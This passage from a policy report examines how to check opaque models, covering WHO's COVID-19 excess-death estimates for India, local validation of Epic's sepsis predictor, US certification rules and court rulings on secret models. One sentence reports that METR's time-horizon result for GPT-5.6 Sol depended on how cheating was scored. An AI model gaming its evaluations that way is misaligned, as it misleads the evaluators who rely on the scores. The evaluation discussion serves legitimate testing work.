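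WHO's team published intervals and explained how it had chosen the variables. It reran the analysis with one country removed at a time, which was very close to the test India had requested. Removing countries could not validate the estimate for India, however, because that estimate came from the state shares and not from the equation. The team also dropped some of the states to see how much the answer changed, which was the best available check on the shares. An unnamed WHO official told IndiaSpend that WHO had explained its methods to India several times since December 2021, so the two sides disagree about how much India knew in April.

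In its May statement, the ministry no longer mentioned confidence intervals, but it still rejected WHO's estimate and called the idea that deaths were many times the reported figure "totally removed from reality". It also insisted that WHO accept data a member state had collected under its own laws. More disclosure from WHO could not have met that demand, because it was about who had the authority to state India's death toll.

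The size of the death toll was probably a large part of the Indian government's objection. In April the ministry had said that "India's basic objection has not been with the result", but this is hard to believe given how the government had responded to similar totals that other researchers reached by different methods. *Three New Estimates of India's All-Cause Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) gives 3.4 million deaths through June 2021 from seven states' registrations, about 4 million from infection rates and 4.9 million from a household survey. The government's rebuttals of such work used words like "speculative" and "fallacious", according to The Wire Science. A flaw in one method would be a good reason to reject one estimate, but the government rejected high estimates from several methods.

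### What consultation changed

WHO asked its member states to comment on its methods and "sign off" on adjusted counts of their deaths. Between September and November 2021, 113 countries named someone to take part and 45 of those people gave feedback, according to India's statement to the UN. That is fewer than a quarter of WHO's 194 members. WHO still presented the estimates as the result of "close consultation" with countries (UN News, *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19*).

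The talks with India probably improved the work. Wakefield said the global results were ready in December 2021, but because India was unhappy, his team did far more checks. "The paper's actually a lot better because of this wait," he said in Medical Dialogues' *NYT claims on India's covid-19 death toll create stir*.

There is much less evidence that consultation made anyone accept the figures. India still rejected them after months of meetings. MacFeely said that no other country shared its objections, although India claimed that China, Iran, Bangladesh, Syria, Ethiopia and Egypt had also raised questions. Most of the other governments may have had less to dispute. For countries with complete records, WHO used the government's own count of total deaths and had to model only the baseline. Governments with no records had no figures of their own to defend.

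### What India's own figures later showed

The 2020 death figures that India published in May 2022 seemed to support the government. Registrars had recorded 8.12 million deaths, 475,000 more than in 2019, which was a smaller increase than the one from 2018 to 2019. The ministry also said that India had registered 99.9% of all deaths in 2020, up from 92% in 2019.

That percentage is difficult to accept. The ministry's table implies that total deaths fell from 8.30 million in 2019 to 8.12 million in 2020. India reported roughly 146,000 COVID-19 deaths that year, so deaths from other causes would have had to fall by about 330,000. Lockdowns prevented some deaths, but the survey that India uses to estimate total deaths probably missed many others. Officials who ran the survey told Gupta and Banaji that the pandemic and lockdown had disrupted their data collection (*Will the Government Finally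 Acknowledge the Scale of India's Covid-19 Tragedy*, 2025).

India did not publish its death registrations for 2021, the year of the Delta wave, until May 2025. The total was 10.22 million, compared with 7.64 million in 2019. Including the increase in 2020, India registered about 3.06 million more deaths over the two years than it would have if registrations had stayed at the 2019 level.

Some deaths go unregistered, so Gupta and Banaji divide this figure by the share of deaths that India registers. The official sample survey's share for 2019 is 92%, which gives 3.3 million excess deaths. They prefer the 71.6% share from the National Family Health Survey, in which households report whether they registered a death. That share gives 4.3 million. Their case for the lower share is fairly strong, because the sample survey includes too few old people and registrars in several states record more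 deaths than the survey's estimate of all deaths.

The government used the same registrations to reach a much lower figure. In ThePrint's *Excess Covid deaths for 2021 stand at 15.7 lakh, not 21 lakh*, unnamed officials said that registered deaths had been growing by 6.42% a year before the pandemic, because of a larger population and better registration. They extended this trend to 2021 and counted only deaths above it, which gave 1.55 million excess deaths, less than a third of WHO's estimate.

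| Estimate for 2020 and 2021 | Baseline | Share of deaths registered | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian government analysis | Registrations grow 6.42% a year | No correction | 1.55 million |
| Increase in registrations | Same as 2019 | No correction | 3.06 million |
| Gupta and Banaji, lower figure | Same as 2019 | 92% | 3.3 million |
| Gupta and Banaji, preferred figure | Same as 2019 | 71.6% | 4.3 million |
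| WHO | Global Health Estimates | State figures scaled up | 4.7 million (3.31 to 6.48 million) |

The government's baseline conflicts with its earlier claims about registration. If India already registered 92% of deaths in 2019, perfect registration would have raised the count by at most 8.7%, but two years of growth at 6.42% a year would raise it by 13.3%. To make up the difference, the real number of deaths would have had to rise by about 4% in two years without a pandemic, when India's mortality had been flattening.

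The 2022 figures provide a better test. The government's trend implies about 9.2 million registrations that year, but the actual number was 8.65 million (Rediff, 2025). Better registration therefore explains little of the jump in 2021, since registration is unlikely to have improved sharply for one year and then worsened.

But the 2022 figures also suggest that the 2019 baseline is too low. Registrations were still about 1 million higher than in 2019, and the pandemic's lingering effects probably explain only part of that increase. If normal registrations grew steadily from the 2019 level to the 2022 level, by about 4.2% a year, the excess for 2020 and 2021 falls to about 2.1 million. Dividing by 71.6% raises it to 2.9 million, still below the lower end of WHO's interval.

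Death registration may also have got worse during the pandemic, which would raise the estimates further. Gupta and Banaji calculate that a drop of only 3% to 4% in 2020 would raise that year's excess deaths from 0.66 million to 1.2 million. The effect is large because the drop would hide some deaths of every kind, not just the excess ones.

The later data therefore show fairly conclusively that the official toll was several times too low as a measure of the pandemic's impact, but they do not show that 4.7 million was right. Even the government's figure of 1.55 million is more than three times the reported COVID-19 toll. India's sample survey, which Gupta and Banaji consider unreliable for these years, gives 1.9 million, according to Scroll.

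Some of the people who have judged the new data have earlier estimates to defend. Gupta and Banaji had published a central estimate of 3.8 million excess deaths from April 2020 to June 2021. Bhramar Mukherjee, who advised WHO, wrote *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) with Salvatore and Wahl. They find 2.4 million excess deaths in 2021 alone, 7.2 times the COVID-19 deaths reported that year. But anyone can now repeat their arithmetic with official figures.

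### What registration cannot settle

A register of deaths does not show how many people COVID-19 killed. In India, doctors certified the cause of only 23% of registered deaths in 2021, according to IndiaSpend's *India's Death Registration Improves, But Cause Of Death Records Still Elusive*. Salvatore and colleagues think that most of the excess deaths were unrecognised COVID-19 deaths, partly because excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths peaked at the same time. This seems likely, but counting death certificates cannot confirm it.

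An Indian health expert quoted in Firstpost's *India's top health experts question WHO report on COVID deaths* argued that families would have revealed any missed deaths by claiming the compensation India offered for COVID-19 deaths. But families needed a death certificate to claim it, and almost half of the people whose deaths were registered in 2021 had received no medical attention when they died. A low number of claims is therefore weak evidence against missed deaths.

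The totals for individual states are even less certain than the national one. The University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) estimated 4.1 million excess deaths for India, close to Gupta and Banaji's preferred figure. But its paper, *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, lists Gujarat among the states with excess death rates below the global average. The later registrations showed an average increase of 35% a year in Gujarat, the largest of any big state. Better registration can't explain much of this increase, because Gujarat had registered at least 91% of its deaths before the pandemic. Salvatore and colleagues put the state's excess deaths in 2021 at about 43 times its reported COVID-19 deaths.

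IHME's national figure may have been about right because errors in different states cancelled out. The same could be true of WHO's. A health minister in Gujarat who needed to know how many people in the state had died would have had good reason to distrust an estimate that was accurate enough for the whole country.

Even if a government is right that real records are better than a model in principle, its own records may still need checking. Telangana registered fewer deaths a year during the pandemic than in 2019, even though journalists had found a large surge in its capital, Hyderabad. Gupta and Banaji suspect something is wrong with the state's data.

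### Which estimates the government accepted

In 2022, India said it objected to "the use of mathematical models" when authentic data existed, but in practice it did not object to all models. Jha told IndiaSpend that the government had used WHO's Global Health Estimates for 2019 in its own published research, the same estimates it refused to accept as a baseline for pandemic deaths. The government also used a projection to calculate expected deaths in its 2025 analysis, and that projection was less sophisticated than WHO's.

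The government also drew favourable conclusions from weak data. Its 2021 Economic Survey praised Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat and Bihar for restricting the spread of COVID-19 better than other states. Gupta and Banaji later found more than 20 excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death in each of the three. States that searched for COVID-19 less thoroughly appeared safer, while Kerala, which recorded most of its pandemic deaths, drew criticism for its high numbers.

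Gupta and Banaji argue that political pressure from the central government encouraged officials to collect data badly or manipulate it. They offer no direct evidence of anyone's motives in the dispute with WHO. Some officials may sincerely have believed that a century-old registration service had better information about Indian deaths than a team of foreign statisticians. The government did not give the statisticians the service's monthly figures, which made this view less persuasive.

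WHO could not compel India to provide the two years of figures it withheld. The main consequences were a place in Tier II and a less certain estimate, whereas under the Basel rules, a bank that cannot produce a day's figures has that day counted against its model. The ministry then cited the gap between WHO's two results for India as a reason to doubt the whole exercise, although WHO had modelled India's deaths only because it lacked the national figures.

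## Does testing on local data settle the matter?

WHO could not check its estimate for India against national death registrations for 2021, because India did not publish them until 2025. A hospital that buys a program to predict which patients will become seriously ill can usually find out within days or weeks how accurate the predictions were, even if the vendor never shows it the code. Several American hospitals have done this with a widely used model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

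A model that works well in one hospital can fail in another for several reasons. A cancer centre's patients, for example, are often sicker and harder to assess than a suburban hospital's. Hospitals also don't all run the same blood tests or describe illnesses in the same way. If doctors in one hospital order antibiotics at the first hint of infection, an antibiotic order is weaker evidence of infection there than in a hospital where doctors wait. The disease may also be more common in one place than in the other.

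### The Michigan test

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use records software made by Epic Systems. Epic's first sepsis model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it with data from three health care organisations, none of which was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores, updated every 15 minutes, with a definition of sepsis close to the ones Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use. Their published totals give the following counts.

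| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of the patients without sepsis (its specificity). Of the patients it flagged, 88% did not have sepsis.

Epic had advertised the model's accuracy using a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

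### How prevalence changes the alerts

Even if the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same everywhere, its alerts would be more reliable in some hospitals than in others. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of patients who have sepsis, the share of alerts that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 patients, with the Michigan values of 33% and 83%.

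| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | 4% |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | 13% |
| 14% | 46 | 146 | 24% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes from row to row, because most patients in every row do not have sepsis. The number of correct alerts rises with the number of patients who do. A hospital in the bottom row could therefore accurately report that about a quarter of its alerts were right, while a hospital in the top row that bought the same model would find that only about 1 in 25 were.

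Sensitivity and specificity vary between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Higher prevalence by itself makes each alert more likely to be right, but patients in hospitals with more sepsis may also be harder to classify.

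### What counts as a useful prediction

Epic's claim and the Michigan result are less contradictory than they look. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic developed the model with cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the start of the illness from when a clinician intervened. He thought billing codes were a poor guide because hospitals bill differently, and noted that clinicians miss some cases. But he said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition.

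The timing of the scores mattered even more. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues went back to Michigan's records and examined 77,582 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

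The drop probably occurred because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises and she gets an alert about a condition she already suspected. The model also has little data early in a patient's stay, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, the 0.47 is the most relevant figure for a hospital that wants earlier warnings.

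Testing on local data did not settle how good the model was, because the same model in the same hospital scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.87 depending on which predictions the researchers counted. METR had the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating. An official who asks a hospital for a local test should also say in advance what the model is supposed to predict and how early.

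Other hospitals had mixed results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of only 14.7% in two county emergency departments. The median lead time was zero minutes, so at least half of the correct alerts gave no advance warning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several independent tests of the first model.

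### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a hypothetical configuration with a low alert threshold, which would suit a team that wanted to flag as many possible cases as it could. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes the company as saying that a higher threshold would be better for ordinary doctors and nurses. The objection is weak because the threshold was 6, which Michigan used in practice and which was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have increased the share of missed cases, which was already two thirds. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

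Epic also said hospitals need to validate and tune the model before using it (Tech Brew, 2021). That is good advice, but it means the advertised accuracy was a poor guide to how accurate the model would be for a buyer.

The company's best point was that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors might have treated some of them sooner. But the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations in total, so staff would have had to look into about 38 to find each of these patients.

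Some evidence suggests that the model helped patients anyway. A study of 11,500 patients linked it to a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, staff at one organisation using the model describe randomly assigning about 600 patients to standard care with or without the alerts. After five months, they decided it would be unethical to withhold the alerts from emergency patients. They were describing their own programme, which also redesigned how staff respond to sepsis. Still, a mediocre predictor can be worth having if it makes busy staff check on the right patients a little sooner. Testing the predictions doesn't measure that benefit, so a hospital can find out only by comparing patients with and without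 the alerts.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022 with a different algorithm, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The new version did better than the first at every site. Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were also much closer to what the outside researchers found.

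To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which each hospital would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% | Share of alerts that are correct | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
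| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory could wait until 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

MetroHealth had the least sepsis, so the prevalence formula predicts that its alerts would be the least reliable. At Michigan's specificity of 83%, only about 6% of them would have been correct. But the model's specificity at MetroHealth was 96%, and 20% of the alerts were correct. The researchers suspect that the model is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than infections they catch in the hospital. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own data, because adjusting the developer's figures for local prevalence isn't enough.

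The last column shows cases the researchers excluded because the model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. If these count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases instead of 60%.

The better version had also not fully replaced the old one. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations were using the new model, but more than 100 were still using the original.

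### What US regulators require

Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues. American regulators have tried to help buyers mainly through disclosure. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical records software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. A 2024 rule, HTI-1, required developers of certified software to let some users see information about its predictive tools. This information includes each tool's proper use, its known risks and how the developer maintains it, according to Healthcare Dive. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* explains that the disclosures, often called AI model cards, were also supposed to show how the developer had trained and validated the tool.

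The rule put these duties on developers and did not require hospitals to run local tests. A card alone would probably not have prevented the problem with Epic's first model, because Epic's information sheet already gave accuracy figures that were correct under Epic's own definition of sepsis. But a card that described the billing codes would have given an expert buyer a good reason to test the model before using it.

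In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the model cards as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cited a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy the software, wanted to keep the cards, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

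ONC received more than 6,400 comments and dropped many of its proposals. Its final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria. But it abolishes the model cards and no longer requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools or submit plans for testing their software in real settings. The rule takes effect on 28 December, but most of the removals and revised reporting requirements phase in on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

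ONC reasoned from developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information. This is not very convincing, because developers wanted less paperwork and a nurse on a busy ward was never the most likely reader. The information was more useful to the few people in each hospital who choose software and decide how to test it.

Some developers will still have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law or the Food and Drug Administration's rules. But hospitals will have to do more of the checking, as commenters warned ONC, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Hospitals should not expect lower prices in return, because ONC expects developers to spend their savings on innovation instead. American banks have been in a similar position since April, when their supervisors stopped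 telling them to require test results from vendors.

New rules on testing are still possible. Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy* reports that in December 2025 the health department also asked for public comments on how to regulate AI in clinical care, including how to evaluate the AI and who should be liable.

### How much officials value local evidence

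Officials seem to find local evidence persuasive. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) surveyed 172 people, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. About half were government officials from low- and middle-income countries, and most of the rest worked for international organisations.

Each person repeatedly chose between two imaginary programmes for raising enrolment. Every programme came with a study that had found an increase of 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. The studies also differed in their method, their margin of error (1 point or 10) and whether they came from the official's own country, a neighbouring one or another region. Some programmes had a local expert's recommendation.

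The researchers then calculated how large an effect people would give up to get each feature. For government officials, each extra percentage point of effect multiplied the odds of choosing a programme by 1.050. A study from their own country, instead of another region, multiplied the odds by 1.364. The local study was therefore worth

ln(1.364) / ln(1.050) ≈ 6.4 percentage points.

A local expert's recommendation was worth 5.4 points. Vivalt and colleagues revised these figures to 5.8 and 5.0 in a later version. Both are large, since the median effect on enrolment was 5.1 points in a set of 36 programmes that pay families who meet certain conditions. An official might therefore pass over a programme that worked about 5 points better because the evidence came from somewhere else.

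The estimates are imprecise, however. The 2024 standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 12.5 points for the local study. Officials also valued a randomised trial 3.8 points more than an observational study, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero or larger than the value of local evidence. The experiment shows fairly well that officials like local evidence, but not that they prefer it to good methods. The choices were also hypothetical, and people who attend workshops on evaluation probably care about evidence more than most officials do.

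Preferring local evidence is reasonable up to a point. According to World Bank slides, using one study's result to predict another's gets the direction of the effect right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

More worryingly, government officials gave little weight to the margin of error. They valued a margin of 1 point rather than 10 only as much as an extra 1.4 points of effect, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The group from international organisations valued it as much as an extra 6.2 points. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports related experiments in which people were relatively insensitive to confidence intervals and changed their minds more in response to good news. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* describes experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies,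 who were persuaded as much by weak evidence as by strong evidence when the reported effects were large. Policymakers who weigh evidence this way could easily put too much trust in a small local test with a flattering result.

### When a local test is not enough

Many local tests are bound to be small. A hospital with 1,000 patients a year and a sepsis rate of 2% sees 20 cases. If the model catches 7 of them, its measured sensitivity is 35%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 15% to 59%. To measure a sensitivity of 33% to within five points either way, the hospital would need about 340 cases, or 17 years of data. Epic replaced its first sepsis model after about four years. Local testing for much rarer outcomes has the same problem as testing hurricane models against outcomes, which would take centuries.

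The test can also change the result. Once alerts are running, doctors may order more blood cultures and antibiotics for the patients that the model flags. The 2026 study used a definition of sepsis that depends partly on those orders, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring. A safer design is to record a model's scores without showing them to anyone. The four health systems could not do this with both versions because they relied on the alerts to care for patients.

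A good result can also go out of date. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about a month of its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that a change in the mix of patients could have caused the increase in alerts. A vendor can also change the model, and Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* found that outsiders often cannot tell which version of an AI model they are using. A hospital should therefore repeat its test after an update and whenever its patients change substantially.

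Places with poor records face the greatest difficulty. A hospital needs a history of past patients to tune Epic's second model, and it needs quick blood tests to get reliable early scores. A clinic without either may get worse predictions and have no good way to find out. WHO's estimates of pandemic deaths had the same problem, since they relied most on modelling in countries with the fewest records to check it against.

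### Local tests of AI capabilities

For an AI model, a local test could mean a test in a country's own language or on its own computer systems.

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model will help someone who asks in Hungarian to plan an attack. It could have Hungarian-speaking experts translate a set of dangerous questions and compare the model's answers with those it gives in English. If the model scores 80% in English and 50% in Hungarian, the translation might be at fault, so the government should also have experts answer both sets.

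Local validation of a sepsis model shows a hospital how the model performs on its own patients. Local testing is less informative about misuse of an AI model, because the people who misuse it need not be local. A low score in Hungarian would be useful to an office planning to buy the model for its staff, but it would do little to reassure anyone worried about attacks, because an attacker in Hungary can write in English. If the model refused dangerous requests in English but answered them in Hungarian, people everywhere would have reason to worry, since anyone can use translation software.

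Tests on a country's own systems are more promising. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because its simulations had no active defenders. A bank could build an isolated copy of its network, with its usual monitoring and security staff, and let a model attack it. Before the test, the bank should decide what counts as success, such as taking control of a payment system before anyone notices. It should also record which flaws its staff already knew about, because a model that finds only those adds little, just as a sepsis alert adds little if doctors have already started antibiotics.

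The prevalence formula also applies to misuse filters. Suppose a filter catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a service where 1 request in 100 is malicious, nearly half of the flagged requests will be malicious, but on one where 1 in 10,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% will be. A government department that relied on the developer's results from the first service would be unprepared for the share of flags on the second that were false alarms.

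These tests require access to the model, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to get access to Mythos. They also cost money to build and repeat. Smaller countries could agree on one procedure, run it separately on their own systems and pool the results. The four American health systems did much the same with Epic's second model, without sharing any patient data.

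## What do courts require when a model is secret?

A hospital that distrusts its sepsis model can test it, but a drug company that distrusts a government's model, or a defendant who distrusts the software that matched his DNA, may have to ask a judge for access first. Judges treat rules and policies separately from decisions about individuals. When a public body bases a rule or policy on a model the public cannot see, the case mostly depends on whether people had enough information to comment usefully. When anyone uses such a model to judge a particular person, the case depends on whether that person had a fair chance to challenge the result.

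### Eisai and the read-only model

The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England and Wales on which drugs are worth their price. It compares drugs by the cost of each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life adjusted for the patient's health. NICE generally accepts a cost of about £20,000 per QALY and normally refuses anything above £30,000, according to the High Court's *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009).

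A small change in a model can decide whether patients get a drug. Suppose a drug costs £1,000 more per patient than the alternative, and a model predicts that it adds 0.04 QALYs. The cost is £25,000 per QALY, which NICE might accept. If the drug really adds 0.03, the cost is about £33,000 per QALY, and NICE would normally refuse.

After NICE restricted the use of the Alzheimer's drug Aricept, Eisai, which sold the drug, wanted to change the assumptions in NICE's model and recalculate the result. It could not, because NICE had given it a read-only copy that showed only the formulas. In 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release a working copy. Lord Justice Richards reasoned that the company might find weaknesses nobody had noticed.

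The court gave no weight to NICE's argument that the model was confidential, because the health secretary had paid for the model, the contract did not forbid disclosure and the read-only copy already contained all the relevant information. NICE also objected to the extra work, but administrative difficulty should not usually outweigh fairness, according to the Legal Action Group's *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*.

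The court ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had consulted and allow them 42 days to comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported that NICE later accepted it had to release working models on request.

### A model that NICE's own committee had not seen

The Servier case was harder because the secret belonged to someone else. Servier made strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug that NICE recommended only for a limited group of patients. Researchers at Sheffield University had built NICE's model with unpublished fracture-risk equations that belonged to Professor John Kanis, who had supplied them on condition that they stay confidential. Hardly anyone besides the lead modeller had seen the model, and the NICE committee that made the recommendation had not.

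NICE could not release even a read-only copy of the model, because readers could have worked out the equations from its results. If a model shows a 10% risk of fracture for a non-smoker and 12% for an otherwise identical smoker, smoking multiplies the risk by 1.2. Someone who made enough of these comparisons could reconstruct much of Kanis's work.

NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, argued that refusing all confidential evidence would harm patients, since the best data on new drugs is often unpublished. Mr Justice Holman accepted that NICE could sometimes promise secrecy and should not break such a promise. But he held that it could make one only in exceptional cases, when the evidence was important enough and NICE had tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. NICE also had to keep the promise as narrow as possible and afterwards take all reasonable steps to get permission.

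NICE failed to take those steps. Kanis wrote in February 2008 that he was willing in principle to make his equations available, and offered to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms. The chief executive never arranged a meeting. A colleague had suggested in an internal email that repeating the request would mean NICE had formally done its duty, and the judge's impression was that NICE had gone through the motions. Kanis later said he was happy to let named people see the model if they promised to keep his data confidential.

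*A model consultation?* (Dedman and Brasted, 2009) treats Eisai and Servier together as guidance on balancing disclosure and confidentiality. The main practical lesson is that a public body cannot rely on somebody else's confidentiality agreement unless it shows that it needed the agreement and made a real effort to have its terms relaxed.

### What US agencies have to publish

American agencies must usually publish a notice of a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. In Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the public must also get the data behind the proposal in time to criticise it.

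The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material, partly because of tests at a plant in Pennsylvania. It gave manufacturers the test details about four months after adopting the rule. An engineer who examined the data for a cement company calculated that one test had produced about 0.404 pounds per ton, which would exceed the limit, rather than the 0.202 that the EPA reported. The EPA had not answered him, and the court ordered it to do so.

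The same court, the D.C. Circuit, extended this reasoning to partly hidden studies in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had allowed companies to provide broadband over power lines (BPL), and amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC relied on five field studies by its own staff but blacked out parts of them before publication. One otherwise blank page still had the heading "New Information Arguing for Caution on HF BPL".

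The FCC claimed it had not relied on the hidden parts. The judges read them in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. The court ordered the FCC to publish the studies in full and take comments. The FCC was free to disagree with parts of a study, but it could not rely on the study while hiding the parts that might count against it.

The ruling has limits. A challenger must show that it had something useful to say about the missing material. The only reason the FCC gave for secrecy was that the hidden parts were internal staff work, so the court did not decide what an agency should do when publication would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker. Judge David Tatel pointed out that an agency can keep a study out of the record by not relying on it, although it then needs other evidence for its rule.

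Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, agreed to the disclosure only because the court's earlier decisions required it. He argued that the statute requires a description of the issues and contains nothing about releasing studies, and that the Supreme Court in 1978 had barred judges from inventing extra procedures. The majority replied that it was enforcing the statute's existing requirement that people have a meaningful chance to comment. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court, which does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, so the duty to disclose may be less secure than its long history suggests.

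### How far judges defer to a model

American courts generally uphold an agency's model if it bears a rational relationship to the facts, so even when a model is public, a judge may not decide whether it is right. In Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected a model that treated a chemical as a gas although it is solid at ordinary temperatures, but few models fail so plainly. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but not deference on technical facts.

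Agencies still have to explain their choices, as the radio case shows. To estimate interference at a distance, the FCC assumed that a signal weakens by 40 decibels each time the distance increases tenfold. The amateur operators submitted British studies suggesting that 20 decibels might be more accurate. If an inspector measures a signal at 3 metres to estimate its strength at 30, that 20-decibel difference means equipment could emit 100 times as much power under the FCC's assumption and still pass.

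The FCC dismissed the British studies by saying that nobody had submitted new information convincing enough to change the rule. The majority held that this was not an explanation and ordered the FCC to justify its figure or choose another. Kavanaugh disagreed because the evidence conflicted and he thought a short explanation could be enough. The majority had the better argument on these facts, because the FCC called the figure important in deciding whether equipment complied, and another federal agency's study also gave reason to doubt it.

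English judges faced a similar question in Servier's case. In a trial of 4,932 women, those who took Servier's drug had 15% fewer hip fractures, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 39% reduction to a 19% increase. Servier preferred a later analysis of 1,977 older, high-risk women, which found a 36% reduction. European regulators had accepted that analysis when they licensed the drug. NICE did not accept it, and the High Court found NICE's explanation adequate, since researchers who choose a subgroup after a trial are more likely to find a benefit by chance.

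The Court of Appeal reversed this part of the decision in 2010. It held that NICE had to give reasons for departing from the view of a body of similar standing, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal allows challenge to NICE decision* (2010). NICE's caution about the subgroup made statistical sense, but Servier could not properly respond to reasons that NICE had not set out.

### The Gold Standard Science order

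President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on 23 May 2025. It directs federal agencies to publish the data and analyses behind scientific information that is likely to substantially affect important policies or private decisions. They must also publish the models they used, including the source code where applicable, and document how uncertainty in the inputs affects a model's results.

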